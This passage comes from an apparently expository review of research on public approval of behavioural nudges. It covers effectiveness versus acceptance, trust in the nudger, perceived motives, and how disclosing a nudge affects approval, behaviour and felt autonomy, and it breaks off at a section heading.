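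| Convenience | Vegetables included in a meal by default | 199 |
| Size | Smaller portions of fries | 317 |

The calorie label, the standard deliberative nudge in this literature, has the smallest expected reduction. The expected reduction from changing portion sizes is almost six times as large. But automatic nudges do not always work better than deliberative ones. Putting healthy food in a visible place is an automatic nudge that works through salience, and its expected reduction is smaller than that of colored labels, which help people judge what they are buying.

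In *Effectiveness or Consumer Acceptance?*, Cadario and Chandon (2019) compared how well nudges worked with how many people approved of them. Overall, 64% of women and 52% of men approved of the nudges, but only 43% of respondents approved of changing package and portion sizes, the most effective type. Chandon (2021), in *Designing with the grain of human behaviour*, reports a correlation of −0.57 between measured effectiveness and approval across the seven types, meaning that more effective types tended to get less approval.

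Seven data points are too few to establish a general rule. If approval were unrelated to effectiveness, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, almost one time in five. Portion size is also an unusual nudge, because customers who get fewer fries may feel shortchanged. Its low approval may reflect that loss rather than suspicion of methods that work.

Respondents seemed to want nudges to work. Cadario and Chandon found that approval was higher for nudges that people believed to be effective, and for those they thought good for both health and business. Petrescu and colleagues found that perceived effectiveness was the strongest predictor of acceptance for all five measures against sugary drinks, in both Britain and the United States. Some of this link may arise because people rate policies they like as more effective. Still, approval rose with perceived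 effectiveness but fell with measured effectiveness, so people must often be wrong about what works. Cadario and Chandon recommend correcting these mistakes.

### Why some people still prefer information

Mistaken beliefs about effectiveness probably explain some of the initial preference for deliberative nudges. Jung and Mellers' respondents thought information was more necessary than defaults for changing behavior. People who believe this may prefer education only because they want the policy to succeed, and they should switch when they learn that the default succeeds more often. In Sunstein's experiment, the deliberative nudge lost, on net, about a fifth of its supporters on smoking and saving, and about a sixth on energy and water. Some of those who switched may have already guessed that the default worked a little better, but switched only when told that its advantage was significant.

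Field evidence suggests that people can easily expect too much from labels. Chandon reports a ten-week trial of four nutrition labels in 60 French supermarkets, covering 1.6 million purchases. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in a laboratory study that tested the same labels with similar methods. The labels slightly increased purchases of healthier products but had no effect on purchases of unhealthy ones. If laboratory researchers can overestimate the effects of labels this much, ordinary respondents are unlikely to judge them well.

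Mistaken beliefs can explain why people still prefer information after hearing that the alternative works better only if they don't accept what they heard, which is a serious possibility. Sunstein asked people to assume that the automatic nudge was more effective, but a respondent who is sure that scary pictures don't stop anyone from smoking may not be able to set that belief aside. It sounds even less likely that background music makes people eat better, so a student who chose the labels over the music may have suspected that the labels worked just as well.

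Respondents may be right to distrust a general claim that defaults work better than education, even if a particular default does work better than a particular education program. *When Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?* reworked an earlier comparison of costs and benefits that had favored nudges, and found that nudges did not consistently outperform traditional policies once the costs were counted properly.

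People also seem to find an effect easier to believe after experiencing it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Are You Nudging Me?* describes an experiment in which H. Min Bang, Suzanne Shu and Elke Weber had 226 people make choices framed in two ways, such as lives saved and lives lost. Participants rated this kind of influence as more effective after experiencing it than after only reading about it. Those who learned that their choices had been inconsistent rated it higher still. Giving people a similar demonstration before Sunstein's questions would show how many of the holdouts were skeptics, because skeptics should become more willing to switch and people who object on principle should not.

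The remaining explanation is that people value **agency**, meaning making the decision themselves, and will accept worse results to keep it. The savings experiment is the best evidence for this. Students who would have joined the plan had little reason to doubt its merits, yet many disliked having the government enroll everyone. In the music experiment, almost nobody opposed the goal of eating less unhealthy food, but 35% of Germans, 45% of Israelis and 31% of Americans viewed the government's use of music negatively. No more than 6% in any country viewed the labels negatively.

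Arad and Rubinstein also asked the students how much they agreed with various objections to the music. Students in Germany and Israel who thought it wrong for the government to influence people without their knowledge had clearly more negative attitudes, even with the other objections held constant. In the United States this objection made no significant difference. American students' opposition was more closely related to the worry that people would stop taking responsibility for their health. It may also have been related to the worry that the government would go on to use such methods where people disagree about the right choice.

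People can oppose a nudge because they worry about what the government might do next or because they want to decide for themselves. The share of Americans who preferred labels even if they were less effective fell from 55% to 36% when employers, rather than the government, played the music. The music would have bypassed their thinking in the same way, so distrust of the government must have contributed to some of the American opposition. The share fell less in Germany, from 61% to 58%, and in Israel, from 67% to 59%, which fits better with an objection to the method.

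Even a respondent who believes that automatic enrollment works better and doesn't mind defaults may have a reason to choose education. Sunstein's retirement question compared the two nudges only by how well they promoted retirement saving. An employee who learns about interest rates and fees may also choose a better mortgage, which automatic enrollment wouldn't help her do. If she chose education for that reason, she would be giving up some retirement saving for benefits the question left out. Her answer would look the same as that of someone who wanted to make her own decisions no matter how much less she saved.

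## How trust in the nudger changes approval

In Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, American students minded background music in a cafeteria less when an employer played it than when the government did. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* cites six studies on the importance of who runs a nudge. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2018) suggest in *Choice architecture 2.0* that this might matter because people facing a choice often try to work out what its designer believes and wants. A customer who finds fruit where the pudding used to be may wonder whether the manager cares about her health or has found a cheaper supplier, and her answer may affect how she feels about the fruit.

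### Trust in institutions in five countries

Sunstein and colleagues focused their most recent international survey on trust. They surveyed 1,002 people in the Flemish part of Belgium in 2017 and, in early 2018, 966 in Denmark, 1,535 in Germany, 1,017 in South Korea and 1,012 in the United States. Respondents approved or disapproved of the usual 15 policies. They also rated their trust in ten institutions from 1 to 7: the armed forces, the police, the courts, the government, political parties, parliament, the civil service, universities, the European Union and the United Nations. The ratings add up to a trust score between 10 and 70.

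Each extra point on this score was associated with about 0.33 percentage points more approval, after adjusting for country, age, schooling, political views, concern about the environment and many other characteristics. Someone who trusted every institution one point more than her neighbor would therefore approve of about half a policy more out of the 15. The difference in approval between the lowest and highest possible scores is about 20 percentage points, or three policies, and it is larger for some policies. An average person with the lowest trust score had an estimated chance of about 55% of approving of the encouraged green electricity default, compared with almost 95% for someone with the highest.

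People who trust institutions seem to be more favorable to all of these policies, including those that leave little room for abuse. The gap in approval between the lowest and highest trust scores was about 20 points for subliminal advertising, 23 for campaigns and mandated information, 18 for defaults and 16 for the other mandates. The gap was not largest for subliminal advertising, even though nobody in the cinema could check what the government was showing.

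Trust may raise approval, but these figures would look much the same if it didn't. People who want the government to do more about health and the environment may both trust public institutions and like the policies. The adjustments for political views and environmental concern remove only the part of this overlap that a few survey questions can measure. Approval could also raise trust, if people come to trust a government because they like what it does.

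A third possibility is that some respondents give favorable answers to everything. Such respondents should also have produced a correlation between approval and trust in other people, but the survey found none. The link therefore seems specific to trust in institutions, though this doesn't establish its direction. Sunstein and colleagues recommend that governments earn trust by consulting the public and responding to objections, but acknowledge that they did not test whether this would make nudges more popular.

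### Why trust does not explain the gaps between countries

The survey also allows a better test of whether trust explains the differences in approval between countries, by comparing people with the same trust score. Among respondents who were alike in trust and the other measured characteristics, average approval was still about 21 percentage points higher in South Korea than in Denmark. That is as large as the estimated difference between people with the lowest and highest possible trust scores. Trust helps predict who approves within these countries, but something else must account for most of the gap between them.

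In *Which Europeans like nudges?*, Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues (2017) looked for other explanations in the 2015 survey. They studied the two European countries with the lowest approval, Denmark and Hungary, and the two with the highest, Britain and Italy. In each country they tested whether age, sex, income, education, region and similar characteristics predicted how many of the 15 policies a person approved of. These characteristics accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation among individuals, or 2% to 3% after a standard correction for the number of characteristics tested.

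Income had opposite effects in different countries. In Denmark, people in higher income groups approved of fewer policies than those in the lowest group. In Britain, low-to-moderate income groups approved of more policies than the lowest group, as did middle-income groups in Italy. Hungary showed no clear relationship. Loibl and colleagues suggest that poorer Danes, who also tended to be younger and less educated, may place more trust in the government and its welfare policies. Without a measure of trust, this remains a guess. Even if it is correct, it doesn't explain why Danes as a whole approve less than Italians.

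Loibl and colleagues also measured how controversial each policy was by counting the characteristics that significantly predicted approval of it. The most controversial policy was the meat-free day in Denmark, traffic-light food labels in Hungary, salt warnings in Britain and the childhood obesity campaign in Italy. They link these results to national debates. In Hungary, for example, a public health tax introduced in 2011 had raised the prices of food products by 29%. The results fit the earlier evidence that Danish and Hungarian reluctance is concentrated on food.

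Counting significant predictors is a crude measure, because larger samples produce more significant results even when opinion is no more divided. Across the 15 policies, Britain had the highest share of significant predictors (21%) and Italy the lowest (10%), but the British sample was more than twice the size of any other. Sample size can't explain the difference between Denmark (20%) and Hungary (12%), whose samples were almost equal.

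### Experts, companies and policy makers

Researchers can learn more about the effect of the nudger by keeping the nudge the same and changing who runs it. Evers, Marchiori and colleagues (2018), in *Citizen approval of nudging interventions promoting healthy eating*, did this with 1,441 people in the United States and seven European countries. Participants read about three measures: placing healthy food more visibly in shops, giving people smaller plates, and making healthier snacks more available, for example in vending machines. For each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve if the food industry, policy makers or "independent experts in the field" implemented it. They later rated how much they trusted each of the three:

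| Nudger | Average approval | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 5.44 | 4.99 |
| Food industry | 5.18 | 3.68 |
| Policy makers | 4.78 | 3.35 |

Approval was 0.66 points higher for experts than for policy makers, a gap nearly as large as the 0.80 points between the most and least popular of the three measures. Average approval was still above the midpoint of 4 for all three nudgers, including policy makers, whom participants on average distrusted.

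Evers and colleagues estimated how much of each gap in approval went along with a gap in trust. Trust accounted for 69% of experts' advantage over policy makers, but only 23% of the food industry's. Participants trusted the industry hardly more than policy makers, yet they were clearly happier for it to rearrange the shelves. Evers and colleagues suggest that people may accept that companies market their products however they like. The word "implemented" may also have mattered, because a supermarket can move its own fruit as a business decision, while a policy maker may have to order the supermarket to move it.

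The same study asked participants how intrusive they found each measure. They rated smaller plates the most intrusive, at 4.10 out of 7, compared with 3.02 for the shop display and 2.95 for the snacks, and approved of them least. Differences in intrusiveness accounted for 29% to 30% of the gaps in approval between the plates and the other two measures. Participants in this study judged intrusiveness themselves, whereas Reisch and Sunstein had ranked their policies in advance.

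All of these percentages depend on the assumption that trust and perceived intrusiveness affect approval, not the reverse. Participants rated approval first, so someone who had just favored the experts' version three times may have called experts trustworthy partly to be consistent. Having participants compare all three nudgers directly also draws their attention to the differences. The samples came from online job platforms, and only 37% of participants were women. Evers and colleagues therefore warn against direct comparisons between countries, although they report some significant differences, such as lower approval in Germany than in Italy.

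In *Whom Do We Trust on Social Policy Interventions?*, Osman, Fenton and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 689 Americans and 978 Britons. Participants read about nudges proposed by either scientists or a government working group. Some nudges were real, such as putting eye-catching pictures in stairwells to encourage people to take the stairs, while others were invented and implausible, such as stirring coffee anticlockwise for two minutes to avoid a cancer risk.

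Participants trusted the scientists more than the working group, even when the scientists proposed invented nudges and the working group proposed real ones. But they also judged the real nudges to be more plausible and more ethical than the invented ones, so they did not accept just anything a scientist proposed. In Queen Mary University of London's *People trust scientific experts more than the government*, Osman argues that the public does scrutinize what experts tell it, provided researchers ask questions that allow it to.

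The experiments offer only indirect evidence about approval, because the comparison between scientists and government measured trust in the proposer. Someone can trust a scientist's motives and still not want the policy. The description of the working group may also have lowered trust, since its members included special interest groups as well as policy makers. People might have trusted a panel of civil servants more.

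### What people think the nudger wants

Two nudgers can differ in competence, in their right to interfere and in what they hope to gain. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018), in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, concentrated on what nudgers hope to gain. Their 226 American participants, who had also taken part in the framing tasks described earlier, read about four changes. Each change came in versions with different nudgers, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they were glad the nudger had made it. They also gave the nudger's likely motive, which the researchers sorted into financial, health, sustainability and other reasons. The ratings were:

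| Change | Company | Government | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller plates | 4.24 | 4.25 | 4.78 |
| Beef described as 75% lean, not 25% fat | 4.09 | 3.50 | – |
| Organ donation default | 3.80 | 4.18 | – |
| Airline carbon fee described as an offset, not a tax | 4.42 | 4.30 | – |

Participants preferred the friend to either organization for the plates. They did not consistently favor companies over governments, or the reverse. They preferred the grocery store to the government for the beef, but the government to an insurance company for organ donation. The difference for the carbon fee was small enough to be due to chance.

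Perceived motives made a larger difference. Changes averaged a rating of 5.09 when participants thought the motive was sustainability, 4.66 when they thought it was health, and 3.72 when they thought it was financial. With the type of change and the nudger held constant, changes with a perceived sustainability or health motive were still rated about 0.9 points higher than those with a perceived financial one. Bang and colleagues conclude that a nudger's intentions matter more than its identity.

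The evidence that perceived motives explain the gap in approval is good for companies and weaker for governments. In the statistical model, companies scored 0.49 points lower than the friend, but the gap shrank to a negligible 0.10 after adjusting for perceived motives. For governments, the gap shrank only from 0.57 to 0.38 points, which is still about two and a half times its standard error. People seem to have preferred the friend even when they thought a government had good intentions.

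The beef result also fits the conclusion poorly. Eighty percent of participants thought that the store had a financial motive, compared with 23% for the government, yet they were gladder when the store made the change. For organ donation, by contrast, participants preferred the government to the insurer as the nudger, and more of them thought it had a health motive (74%, against 50% for the insurer). Participants may have thought it normal for a store to make beef sound appetizing but odd for a government to do so. The food industry's advantage over policy makers in Evers and colleagues' study could have a similar explanation. If so, people care about whether a nudge fits the nudger's normal role as well as about the nudger's motives.

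Bang and colleagues also did not assign the motives, so participants who disliked the smaller plates for some other reason may have been quicker to suspect the restaurant of saving money on food. A researcher could test this by telling half the participants that the restaurant wants to cut costs and the other half that it wants to reduce waste.

**Banks.** Van den Akker and Sunstein's Australian participants were only slightly less willing to use financial nudges if their own bank applied them, even though banks have an obvious financial interest. Participants rated their agreement that they would use each nudge, first in general and then if their bank applied it. The average fell from 3.26 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. The exact drop of 0.065 points (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.078) is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

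This comparison probably understates how much a bank's involvement can matter. The first question named no nudger, but many participants must have pictured a bank, since the nudges dealt with matters such as account balances and credit card repayments. People have also chosen their own bank and may trust it more than they trust banks in general. In addition, the nudges were meant to help customers save. Van den Akker and Sunstein recall that the public was outraged when the Dutch bank ING instead used customers' transactions to identify new parents and advertise investments for their newborns. The survey also measured willingness to use a nudge, which is not quite the same as approval, because a customer may approve of a savings tool that she doesn't need.

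### A friend's advice and a health center's app

Trust can also come from a sense that the other person sees the world as you do. In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) tested whether people object less to influence from such a source, and compared this with the effect of giving reasons. They call the trusted source "preauthorized", meaning that a person has already given it privileged access to her decisions and no longer checks everything she hears from it.

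The respondents were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who read contrastive vignettes based on two stories. In the first story, another person sways the respondent against re-electing the mayor, with or without offering reasons. That person is either a close friend who shares the respondent's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview the respondent doesn't know.

In the second story, a smartphone app strongly influences what the respondent eats. One version of the app sends text messages several times a day with reasons for eating more healthily. The other flashes subliminal images of healthy food and gives no reasons. The local Health and Wellness Center recommends the app. Some respondents read that they were a "health nut" who used the center regularly and was confident its mission matched their interests. Others read that they had never used it and didn't know whether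 its mission matched their interests.

Respondents rated how objectionable, how manipulative and how welcome they would find the influence, each from 1 to 100. The main analysis covered 403 people for the voting story and 428 for the app. The table gives the effect of each factor in points:

| Rating | Voting: reasons given | Voting: trusted source | App: reasons given | App: trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
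| Objectionable | −30 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| Manipulative | −18 | −15 | −22 | −18 |
| Welcome | +26 | +16 | +8 | +28 |

Both factors improved all three ratings in both stories. In the vote story, reasons mattered more than the trusted source, especially for how objectionable the influence seemed. In the app story, the trusted source mattered more, except for how manipulative the influence seemed. Niker and colleagues expected people with a more communitarian outlook to be more forgiving of trusted sources than individualists would be, but the two groups responded alike.

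Differences between the stories could explain the different results. Voters may expect to hear arguments about a mayor, while few people need to be told why vegetables are good for them. The app that gave reasons also sent several messages a day. Some respondents may have found this a nuisance, which would reduce the benefit of giving reasons, especially on the "welcome" rating.

A more serious problem is that the trusted version of the app story changes the respondent as well as the source. A health nut already wants to eat well, so she has a reason to welcome the app even if she doesn't trust the center. Some of the 28-point gain may therefore come from the app matching her personal goals, which van Gestel and colleagues also linked to acceptance. To separate this effect from that of trust, the researchers would have had to describe a health nut who knew nothing about the center.

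Like Felsen and colleagues in their earlier experiment, Niker and colleagues excluded people whose understanding of the story did not match the version they had read. When they then analyzed everyone's answers by what each person had perceived, most results were similar, except that people who thought the app gave reasons did not find it any more welcome. This check is only partly reassuring, because respondents who like an influence may be more likely to believe that it came with reasons or from someone who shares their values.

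**Familiarity and shared worldview** In the voting story, the respondent knew the close friend better than the acquaintance and also knew that he shared her worldview. Niker and colleagues varied these two factors separately in a follow-up with 382 people. Familiarity made the influence 8 points less objectionable, 5 points less manipulative and 6 points more welcome, although the effect on manipulativeness narrowly missed statistical significance. A shared worldview made it 15 points less objectionable, 13 points less manipulative and 18 points more welcome.

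So shared worldview had roughly two to three times the effect of familiarity. The comparison was with a person whose views were unknown, not someone whose views the respondent rejected. Respondents might react more strongly to a known opponent, as Tannenbaum and colleagues' results for policies linked to Bush and Obama suggest.

### Whether trust makes up for missing reasons

Trust could make up for missing reasons in two ways. It could make reasons less important, so that people who demand them from a stranger don't need them from a friend. Or it could raise approval by a fixed amount whether or not the source gives reasons, so a trusted source without reasons might still get more approval than an unknown source with them.

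Niker and colleagues' results give little support to the first idea. In the voting story, reasons improved the ratings by about as much when they came from the friend as when they came from the acquaintance. Reasons also reduced how objectionable people found the app by about as much whether or not they trusted the center. If anything, trust helped the app less when it gave no reasons. According to the fitted model, trusting the center lowered ratings of how manipulative the app seemed by about 26 points when the app gave reasons, but by only about 10 when it flashed subliminal images. The "welcome" ratings leaned in the same direction, though not quite significantly (p = 0.055).

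The second idea fits better. By the model's estimates, a trusted source that gives no reasons is more acceptable than an unknown source that does in some situations but not in others. In the voting story, the friend's influence was about 16 points more objectionable and 10 points less welcome than the acquaintance's, so friendship did not make up for the lack of an argument. For the app, the trusted center's subliminal images were about 8 points less objectionable and 20 points more welcome than the unknown center's text messages.

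Respondents rated the trusted center's images much more welcome than the unknown center's messages, but also slightly more manipulative, by about 4 points. People who trust a source, or share its aims, can evidently welcome an influence without thinking it less manipulative than one they don't want.

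## Whether disclosure changes approval, and how nudged people feel

People who object to being steered without their knowledge should object less once someone tells them about it. Disclosure is easy, but the philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that it makes nudges less effective, because they "work best in the dark". Researchers have since run dozens of experiments testing this claim. Fewer have examined whether disclosure makes people like a nudge more, or how people feel after a nudge has worked on them.

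### What a notice can disclose

In her notice, the canteen manager could disclose that fruit is the default, what the default is for, or how it works, for example that most people keep whatever they are given. A customer can know one of these without the others. He may see at once that fruit is now standard without knowing why.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, argues that a disclosure meant to protect people from manipulation should state at least that a nudge is present and what it steers them toward. Some notable experiments disclosed too little to meet this standard. Michaelsen also cites a review that counted nine kinds of information in disclosures, so participants in two experiments on "transparency" may have been told quite different things.

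Disclosing a nudge can also change approval without changing behavior or how free people feel. A customer may think better of the manager for the notice, but still take the fruit and feel no more or less free. Evidence about what people approve of is therefore not enough to predict what they will do or how they will feel.

### Disclosure and approval

Van den Akker and Sunstein expected their Australian respondents to prefer transparent nudges, and cited nine earlier works in support. Most surveys on this question are weak evidence for such a preference. As Michaelsen points out, they usually compare two different tools, such as information and a default, so respondents may just dislike defaults. Petrescu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the explanation, and found no reliable difference in acceptability.

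Van den Akker and Sunstein also found no effect of disclosure on approval. Explaining how a nudge worked lowered approval by 0.005 points on their five-point scale. Given the standard error, the true effect is probably within about 0.11 points of zero, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The explanation had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including how ethical and how manipulative the nudge seemed, and none changed by more than 0.034 points.

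They suggest that participants didn't need further explanation because the purpose of each nudge was already clear. That may be true, but it doesn't quite match what they tested, since the extra text explained how the nudges worked. A customer can see that automatic transfers are meant to help her save without realizing that they rely on inertia.

The survey format offers a better explanation. Any description of a nudge tells respondents that the nudge is present, so even the "opaque" versions revealed more than a customer might notice while using her bank's app. Van den Akker and Sunstein therefore compared some disclosure with slightly more disclosure. Their result suggests that explaining the mechanism has little further effect once people know about a nudge, but it can't show whether people mind a nudge that nobody has told them about.

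A 2023 German survey seems to contradict them. It asked 409 consumers to rate five food nudges from −3 to +3, each in an original and a modified version. In the original version of one nudge, an online supermarket filled shoppers' carts with climate-friendly groceries. In the modified version, the shop first asked whether they wanted a pre-filled cart. The share who fully accepted the nudge rose from 18.8% to 27.8%, and the researchers treated this as a benefit of transparency. But the question also let shoppers decide whether to have the pre-filled cart. Respondents may have valued that control more than the information, which would fit the objection to tools that decide for people.

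The same survey also tested whether people would approve more of a nudge that was easier to opt out of. In the original version, restaurant guests received a vegetarian menu and had to fetch another menu from the counter if they wanted meat. The modified version put all the dishes on one menu, with the vegetarian ones first. Full rejection fell from 22.0% to 8.6%, and full acceptance rose from 20.3% to 44.8%, a much larger change than for the grocery cart. But sparing diners the need to ask a waiter for butter made no significant difference. For all five nudges, the feeling that a nudge limited freedom of choice was the strongest predictor of rejection.

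These respondents always rated the original version first and the modified one straight afterward, which made any improvement easy to see and may have strongly affected their ratings. *Are Default Nudges Deemed Fairer When They Are More Transparent?* reports three experiments with 1,915 people. Participants thought a disclosed default was fairer than an undisclosed one when they compared the two, but disclosure made the default seem less fair when they made a real choice and had nothing to compare it with.

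One possible reason is that people learn from a disclosure both that someone is trying to influence them and that this person is being open about it. They can appreciate the openness more easily if they have also seen the version without the disclosure. Canteen customers would see only the notice, so they might give the manager less credit for it than she would expect from a survey comparing the two versions.

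### Disclosure and behavior

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of the behavioral evidence. It combines 117 effect sizes from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all. Every experiment compared a disclosed nudge with an undisclosed one.

Of the 117 effects, 55 concerned what people chose. Across these, disclosure made nudges slightly more effective on average, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of the customers had taken the fruit without a notice, an effect of this size would mean about 55% took it with one. Bruns and colleagues found no significant effect of disclosure on the other 62, which concerned perceptions, reactions and intentions, such as satisfaction with the choice or a sense of threatened freedom.

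The increase in effectiveness is doubtful. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and Bruns and colleagues tried several ways to correct for this. Two of the corrections reduced the effect to −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges also disappeared when they looked only at experiments that included a group without any nudge and compared how far each kind of nudge moved people from that baseline.

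Bruns and colleagues also looked for **moderators**, features of the experiments that might make disclosure more or less effective. Disclosure had statistically significant positive effects in experiments conducted online, in those that changed the structure of the decision (as defaults do), and in those on topics grouped as "other". But the differences between these categories and the rest were not statistically significant. Topic came closest (p = 0.08). The average effect of disclosure was 0.23 for "other" topics, but only 0.05 for health, 0.02 for charitable giving and similar behavior, and 0.01 for the environment.

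The "other" group includes several experiments in which the disclosure asked participants to help the researchers. Michaelsen describes a message telling participants that keeping the default would guarantee the success of the research. Online workers depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them, so they have good reason to go along with such a message. A canteen notice wouldn't put customers under the same pressure.

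Most of the evidence also goes against Bovens's claim that disclosure makes nudges less effective, but there are exceptions. Michaelsen reports one experiment on charitable giving in which disclosure reduced the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In another, disclosure made people less likely to keep preselected luxury features in an imagined apartment, but not less likely to keep environmentally friendly ones. People may resist a disclosed nudge mainly when they don't share its purpose, and few experiments have tested nudges toward anything controversial.

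The evidence is also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects. Only two effects come from field experiments, both on food choices, and they average 0.02. This evidence can't show how employees would respond if an employer explained that it had set their pension contributions high because most people never change them.

Many participants also miss the disclosure. In several experiments that Michaelsen reviews, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments, about a third of participants noticed that an option was preselected when nothing pointed it out, and almost 60% noticed when a message told them. Because many people in both groups know about the nudge and many don't, comparing the groups is a weak test of whether knowing matters.

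Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, also found no negative effect of disclosure on average behavior, but their results depended on how long people took to decide. In the 2023 working-paper version, with 623 participants, disclosure made only the slow deciders more likely to keep the default. They may have been the ones who read the message, but they may also differ in other ways.

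A nudge that keeps working after disclosure may still lack people's consent. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 British citizens whether they agreed to be nudged. They then made a donation to a charity of each person's choice the default for everyone, regardless of their answer. The default worked as well on people who had refused as on those who had agreed, and Gerver and colleagues conclude that nudging people against their consent lowers welfare. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they are happy with a nudge, because they can't infer it from people's choices.

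### How people feel after a nudge

Three of the experiments in Michaelsen's overview asked people about their choice after they had made it. In the first two, participants imagined moving into a new apartment and chose between standard appliances and green ones that cost more. In the third, they decided whether to keep a real bonus of 20 cents or give it to hurricane relief. The default was the green or charitable option for some participants and the opposite for others, and a third group had to choose without a default. Everyone then rated how far they had felt in control of the decision:

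| Experiment | Measure | Green or charitable default | No default | Opposite default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances (290 people) | Green appliances chosen, out of 10 | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| | Autonomy, 1 to 9 | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Appliances (606 people) | Green appliances chosen, out of 10 | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| | Autonomy, 1 to 9 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Donation (1,187 people) | Percentage who donated | 44 | 36 | 26 |
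| | Autonomy, 1 to 9 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

The green and charitable defaults changed choices considerably but did not make people feel less autonomous. Over the three experiments, people who had a default were slightly more satisfied with their choice than people who had none.

Some participants did sense an attempt to influence them. In the donation experiment, they rated the threat to their freedom of choice at 2.95 out of 9 with the charitable default and 2.55 without it. But when asked directly whether they objected to how the choice was presented, their answers hardly differed (2.64 with the default and 2.47 without). People can notice some pressure without minding it, especially when it serves a cause such as helping hurricane victims.

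In the second and third experiments, half of the participants also read that the format could influence their choice, and in which direction. For the appliances, the disclosure changed neither choices nor feelings. For the donation, it raised perceived threat from 2.51 to 2.85 and lowered autonomy from 7.99 to 7.84. Both effects were statistically significant but very small.

In the donation experiment, almost half of those who received the disclosure failed a question about it. Among the 313 who passed, 43% donated under the charitable default and 42% when there was no default, so the default may have had little effect on people who understood the disclosure. But these were the people who had read carefully, and they may have been more generous to begin with. They also reported high autonomy.

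### Imagined and experienced nudges

People who only imagine a default are more pessimistic. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, also used a list of green amenities for an apartment, but their 455 participants couldn't choose any. They read the list and an explanation of any technique used in it, then predicted how they would feel. On a five-point scale, expected autonomy averaged 3.36 for those who saw every amenity preselected. It averaged 3.89 both for those who saw a neutral list and for those who saw a direct plea to think of the environment and select as many amenities as possible.

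The explanation included the point that people are often unaware of how nudges influence them, and expected autonomy fell less when a later experiment left this out. Petrescu and colleagues found no such effect on acceptability, so people may expect an influence to reduce their autonomy and still accept it.

*The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) makes a fairer comparison by using the same nudge in both settings. Participants chose whether to spend five extra minutes on a questionnaire without extra pay, and the default nudge preselected the "Longer Version". In the first of three experiments, 451 people only imagined this choice. Those who imagined the default expected to be less satisfied than those who imagined a neutral choice (3.90 against 4.14 out of 5). They also expected less autonomy, but this difference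 was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 454 people actually made the choice. The default raised the share choosing the longer version from 45% to 61%, with no effect on autonomy or satisfaction.

The third experiment randomly assigned 1,322 people to an imagined or a real choice, with no default, an unexplained default or a default that the researchers explained. In the imagined setting, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default, 3.78 with an unexplained default and 3.69 with an explained one. Only the difference between no default and an explained default was statistically significant. In the real setting, neither the default nor the explanation significantly changed how people felt.

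The third experiment has a serious weakness, because the real default barely worked. Among all participants, 49% chose the longer version with the default and 43% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People are unlikely to feel that a default took away their autonomy if it didn't influence them. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, but its participants received no explanation. The appliance experiment with 606 people avoids both problems, since its default had a large effect and disclosure didn't make people feel any less autonomous.

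Wachner and colleagues avoided comparing the imagined and real groups directly, because people may approach the two tasks differently. An effect that is significant in one setting but not the other only suggests that the two differ. But this evidence fits the conclusion of Michaelsen and Sunstein (2023), in *How Do People Evaluate Default Nudges?*, that people are somewhat cautious about defaults when they learn about them in surveys, and less so when they encounter them in choice tasks.

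Ratings of threat show the same contrast. Jung and Mellers' survey respondents rated defaults just above the scale's midpoint as a threat to autonomy, while people who had actually faced the charitable default rated it well below the midpoint. The policies and questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

Wachner and colleagues attribute the gap to a general tendency to overestimate how strongly future events will affect one's feelings. Attention probably contributes, because survey respondents have little to think about except the nudge, while someone choosing a dishwasher also has other concerns, such as rent. People do not seem to need real consequences to feel autonomous, since the choices in the appliance experiments were imaginary too. Perhaps participants felt autonomous because they ticked the boxes themselves.

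Hypothetical questions may therefore be an unreliable way to predict how a nudge will make people feel. Someone who opposes a default because she expects to feel powerless is probably overestimating that feeling, at least when only a few minutes or cents are involved. No one has shown that the same is true of pensions or medical decisions. People may also object for reasons unrelated to their feelings, such as a belief that the government shouldn't be involved in the choice, and feeling content afterward wouldn't answer those objections.

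Reports of experience have the opposite weakness, because people tend to see their actions as their own choices and might report high autonomy even after real manipulation. The subliminal picture of decayed teeth beside the canteen queue would probably get excellent ratings from customers, because none of them would know about it. People answering a survey question at least know what the nudger is doing.

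Only a few studies combine the two kinds of evidence by asking people who made the choice and then learned about the nudge. Their results are less favorable to nudgers. Michaelsen reports that people's opinion of the nudger fell in experiments where they learned about a default only after choosing, but some experiments that disclosed the default in advance found no such drop.

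## Whether approving a nudge means wanting it for oneself

An approval survey asks everyone about a policy, including people it would never affect. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make the people it affects "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden doubts that nudges toward healthy living usually meet this standard. Sunstein answered him partly by citing approval surveys, but people can approve of a policy without wanting it for themselves.

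### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

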